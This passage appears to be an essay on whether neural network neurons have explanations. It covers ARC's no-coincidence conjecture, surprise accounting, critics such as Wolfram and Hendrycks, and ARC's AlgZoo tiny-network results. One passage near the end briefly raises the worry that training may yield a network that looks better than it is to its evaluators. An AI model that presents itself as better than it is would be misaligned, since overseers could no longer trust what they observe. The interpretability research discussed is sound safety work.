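ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, and not just because of a flaw in its wording, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense of the word, and might change its research direction. An early version, about circuits that always output 1, did have such a flaw, because a checker could have succeeded without any advice by trying a few random inputs.

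### Reasons that nobody can read

Even if the conjecture is true, a neuron may have no explanation that fits in 50 words, because the advice can be about as long as the circuit's description, or longer. For a network like GPT-2 XL, an explanation of comparable length could contain billions of numbers.

ARC accepts in *Competing with sampling* that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC wants an algorithm to use the explanation to estimate, for instance, how often the network will do something catastrophic. The no-coincidence principle is therefore a reason to expect explanations only under standards that allow very long ones, and it is little evidence of whether a short English text could explain a neuron.

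The conjecture is also about circuits, which are a different kind of object from neural networks. To say that a network's behaviour is too improbable to be chance, we need to know how networks behave by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function f that each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed numbers.

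The common function ReLU never gives a negative number, so its average is positive and it fails this condition. Every layer makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, the responses to two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, approaching 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.40 from ReLU's output brings its average to zero. A correlation of 0.5 then drops to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually to zero.

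For networks of the second kind, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of the conjecture, in which the rare property is that no input in a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative. Each output is negative about half the time, so a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, just as for circuits. They write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect them inside AI models. If it is true, rare behaviour leaves structure that interpretability could detect.

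Neither conclusion is certain for trained networks. The result assumes random weights and, for most choices of f, a width that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Training also finds networks by gradual improvement, so they may be easier or harder to explain than random networks that happen to have a rare property.

### Does generalising require structure?

Trained networks' ability to generalise is a more direct reason to expect explanations. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) concludes that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can try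 to extract.

On their account, a good explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its final output. This rules out explanations that reach the right output through different intermediate steps. More than one explanation may still meet this requirement, though. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect ways to match intermediate results to neurons in a tiny XOR network.

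Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network might use "alien concepts", which people could never understand however well someone explained them. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and in its strong form, all of it. They consider at least the weak form necessary for interpretability to succeed, but present it as a conjecture and give no arguments for it.

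They also say that the variables a network computes with are generally not its neurons, so even the strong form wouldn't guarantee a short explanation for a neuron that mixes 200 of those variables.

### When there is nothing to explain

The no-coincidence principle applies only to behaviour that would be surprising if it happened by chance. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a way of measuring surprise in bits:

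total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. An explanation costs a bit for each yes-or-no fact it notes that could just as easily have been otherwise. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be 256 bits of surprise. The total falls as one notices more of the circuit's structure:

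| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Given the last observation, one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so the circuit outputs "A or not A", which is always true.

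A list of cases can be a good enough explanation by this measure. If a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other account has a lower total surprise, the list is the best explanation. Under the standards used for neurons so far, by contrast, a long list fails because it exceeds the length budget.

Part of a behaviour may need an explanation while the rest does not. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, while a rough calculation suggests 50%. With so many possible inputs, the gap is far too large to be chance. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, there are only 1,024 different cases, and getting heads on 49% of 1,024 coin tosses is an ordinary result. The explanation has to point out that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it doesn't have to account for the 1% gap.

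For neurons, "has no short explanation" and "needs no explanation" are therefore different claims:

| Neuron | Does it have a short explanation? | Is there a coincidence to explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained neuron that fires on pets and helps the network | yes | yes |
| Neuron with random weights that happens to fire on one word | yes | no |
| Neuron built with coin tosses | no | no |
| Trained neuron that helps the network but follows no short rule | no | yes |

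Gowers's principle applies only to the first and last neurons. There must be a reason the last one is useful, though that reason may be very long. If explanations must be short, the neuron built with coin tosses is just as unexplainable, but nobody misses anything by failing to explain it.

Low scores don't distinguish these last two cases. Researchers could replace a neuron's activations with their average and see whether the network gets worse. If it does, the neuron's activity is useful. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to explain, although another neuron might be doing the same job.

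### Terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against expecting short explanations of AI models. They compare the models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. The weights of a modern AI model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, the model could probably be much smaller.

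Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Programmers did try for decades to write such rules, with little success, which is strong evidence that simple rules don't exist.

Both points are stronger for whole models than for single neurons. GPT-2 XL has roughly 78,000 bits of weights per neuron, so giving every neuron a sixty-token text of about 1,000 bits would compress the network about 80-fold, far less than condensing terabytes into a paragraph would.

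A short text can also rely on what its reader already knows. "Fires on pedestrians" is three words long, and a person can use it to predict when the neuron will fire, even though nobody can write down rules for recognising pedestrians. Hinton's remark is a good reason to doubt that the neuron has a short explanation in computer code that can't call on another network, but not to doubt that it has one in English.

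Their argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that simple rules get wrong, and a summary tends to leave those situations out. An explanation of a neuron might score 0.8 overall but fail in the situations that matter for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability has a poor record. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different set of texts. In another, researchers spent months analysing one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and their account held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. How strongly these failures suggest that there is no explanation depends on how well the methods could have found one. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons,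 so they aren't pessimistic about every unit of analysis.

### Computations that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) argues that training has no tendency to find solutions that people can understand. He relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that the quickest way to find out what a system will do is often to run it step by step.

In one experiment, Wolfram used a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He wanted a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly changed the rule of one random cell and kept the change if it didn't make the result worse. It usually succeeded, and each run found a different solution. Most of the solutions seemed to have no identifiable mechanism and just happened to work. He compares them to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around.

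This task has a simple solution, which is to put a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the random changes normally don't lead there. So a trained system may solve a task in a complicated way even when a simple solution exists.

Wolfram judged the grids mostly by looking at pictures of them, and it is unknown how often this method misses an explanation that exists. If he had looked at pictures of the neurons that Yip and colleagues studied, he might not have noticed that those neurons compute an integral. Surviving for exactly 50 steps is also an arbitrary goal, while language and images have many regularities that a network can use.

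Irreducibility also limits how quickly one can predict a system, which is different from how briefly one can describe it. Wolfram's simplest examples use a single rule with three colours, given by a table of 27 entries. The table takes about 43 bits to write down and is enough to predict every later step perfectly. If an explanation is a program with no time limit, these systems have very short explanations, however irregular they look. They lack one only if an explanation must also predict the system faster than running it step by step.

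Wolfram also allows for exceptions, because every irreducible system contains some "pockets" of regularity. The laws of physics may be examples. He doesn't know whether the pockets in neural networks correspond to anything people care about. A neuron that fires on days of the week would presumably belong to such a pocket.

### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that researchers should explain how a network learns and not expect a compact account of what it has learned.

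Three rules, applied in order, are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although it has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and however many rules one writes down, the ones left out still matter. Knowledge of the world probably resembles Go in this way. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle yields these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them.

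However, even if a network's knowledge of balloons can't be compressed, one of its neurons may fire on balloons. The word "balloon" then explains the neuron, because the reader has learned the same facts about balloons. The argument is most convincing for neurons that fire on inputs that don't share any concept the reader already knows.

One could also treat the training itself as the explanation. AlphaZero used no human data, so its weights can in principle be reproduced from the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, as ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* observes. A fairly short program can therefore predict any neuron in AlphaZero perfectly. But the program has to repeat the entire training before its first prediction, so it would exceed any reasonable time limit. For GPT-2 XL, the program would also have to contain the training texts.

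There may be programs whose length and speed fall between those of the training code, which is short and slow to run, and the weights, which are long and quick to run. ARC suggests that useful advice about a network might consist of a series of such programs. It admits these ideas are half-baked.

ARC has another reason to study training. A network's structure might be as hard to recover from its finished weights as secrets that cryptographers have hidden in a program. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. Lillicrap and Kording also turn to training, but ARC still wants an explanation of the finished network.

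Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of such explanations, and they grant that people may one day understand a trained image network. But they are sceptical that neurons will turn out to be like a gas, which temperature and pressure describe well without mentioning single atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

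### Finding an explanation that exists

A neuron may have an explanation that no one can find. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC founder Paul Christiano calls the search for sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. He sees no simple argument that this search can be done efficiently.

His first idea is that an explanation might be no larger than the network it explains, so a program could build it up during training with about as much computation as the training itself. But he gives a counterexample, the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation longer than the rules that produce the regularity.

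Christiano replies that a pattern can affect the grid only if it comes up often enough. A search that examines about as many random cells as the system simulates should therefore find the pattern too. He considers it plausible that explaining a network never takes much more computation than training and running it, though he had no strong argument for this and had found no clear counterexample.

Critics of ARC's plan also object that some facts about a network have no deeper explanation within it. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people write that way, and the reason they do lies in American history, outside the network. It isn't obvious which other facts are like this. If "the model behaves well when asked to" could also count as a brute fact about the training data, ARC's explanations would be useless for safety.

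ARC answers that researchers may learn facts about the data by observation, but must derive the network's behaviour from its weights. For example, researchers have to count how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because nobody can calculate it. ARC considers observing the data safe because nature hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have produced a network that looks better than it is. ARC admits that it has spent very little time on the details.

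### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

If explanations exist, they should be easiest to find in tiny networks. In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, described in *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

For ARC, an explanation is an estimate of how well a network performs, derived from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs someone tries. A pollster would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's method can count those 100 results, but any conclusion about the other inputs must come from the network's structure. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that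 training put into it.

ARC also uses an easier test, in which the estimate must be at least as accurate as one made by sampling random inputs for the same computing time. For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC reports an algorithm that often does better than sampling, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that a general algorithm has no information about.

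The three networks that ARC discusses in detail read a list of numbers and have to say which is the second largest:

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

For the smallest network, ARC divided all possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, comparing two numbers derived from the weights shows that the network is always right. In the other two, the numbers are equal to within about one part in 2,048, and this difference gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The total surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection that training applied. The same method would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions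 grows exponentially with depth.

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC found approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons. Suppose the list begins 3, 5, 1. Neuron 7 gives the highest number so far minus the latest one, which is 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest, so it gives 3 − 1 = 2. Because the two outputs differ, the omitted number must be the highest so far, and neuron 6's output is the gap between the second-highest number and the latest.

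ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade version. The small errors in ARC's formulas also add up. ARC therefore couldn't derive the 95.3% figure from the weights.

Readers have since described more of this network. One found that four neurons, three of which ARC had already explained, closely follow a weighted sum of the highest and second-highest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the highest appeared. Another reader changed all but the two largest numbers to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100%, and found that the network works differently depending on which of the two comes first. These accounts rely partly on measured activations, so they don't yet meet ARC's standard.

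The failure to explain the network with 432 parameters is a reason to doubt that a full account of a large language model will come soon. The network also supports Wolfram's point about training, because the task has a tidy solution and the trained network seems to use a messier one. But the failure is only weak evidence that no explanation exists, because few people have worked on the network and nobody has measured how likely their methods were to succeed.

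It is even weaker evidence about single neurons. ARC's standard requires an explanation of why the whole network is right 95.3% of the time, but an explanation of neuron 7 only has to predict when it fires, and "the highest number so far minus the latest one" predicts that well. At least six of the 16 neurons now have approximate descriptions of this kind, although nobody fully understands the network.

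ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure in a network and using it in an estimate. It writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". Such failures should lower confidence that every trained network has an explanation in ARC's sense.
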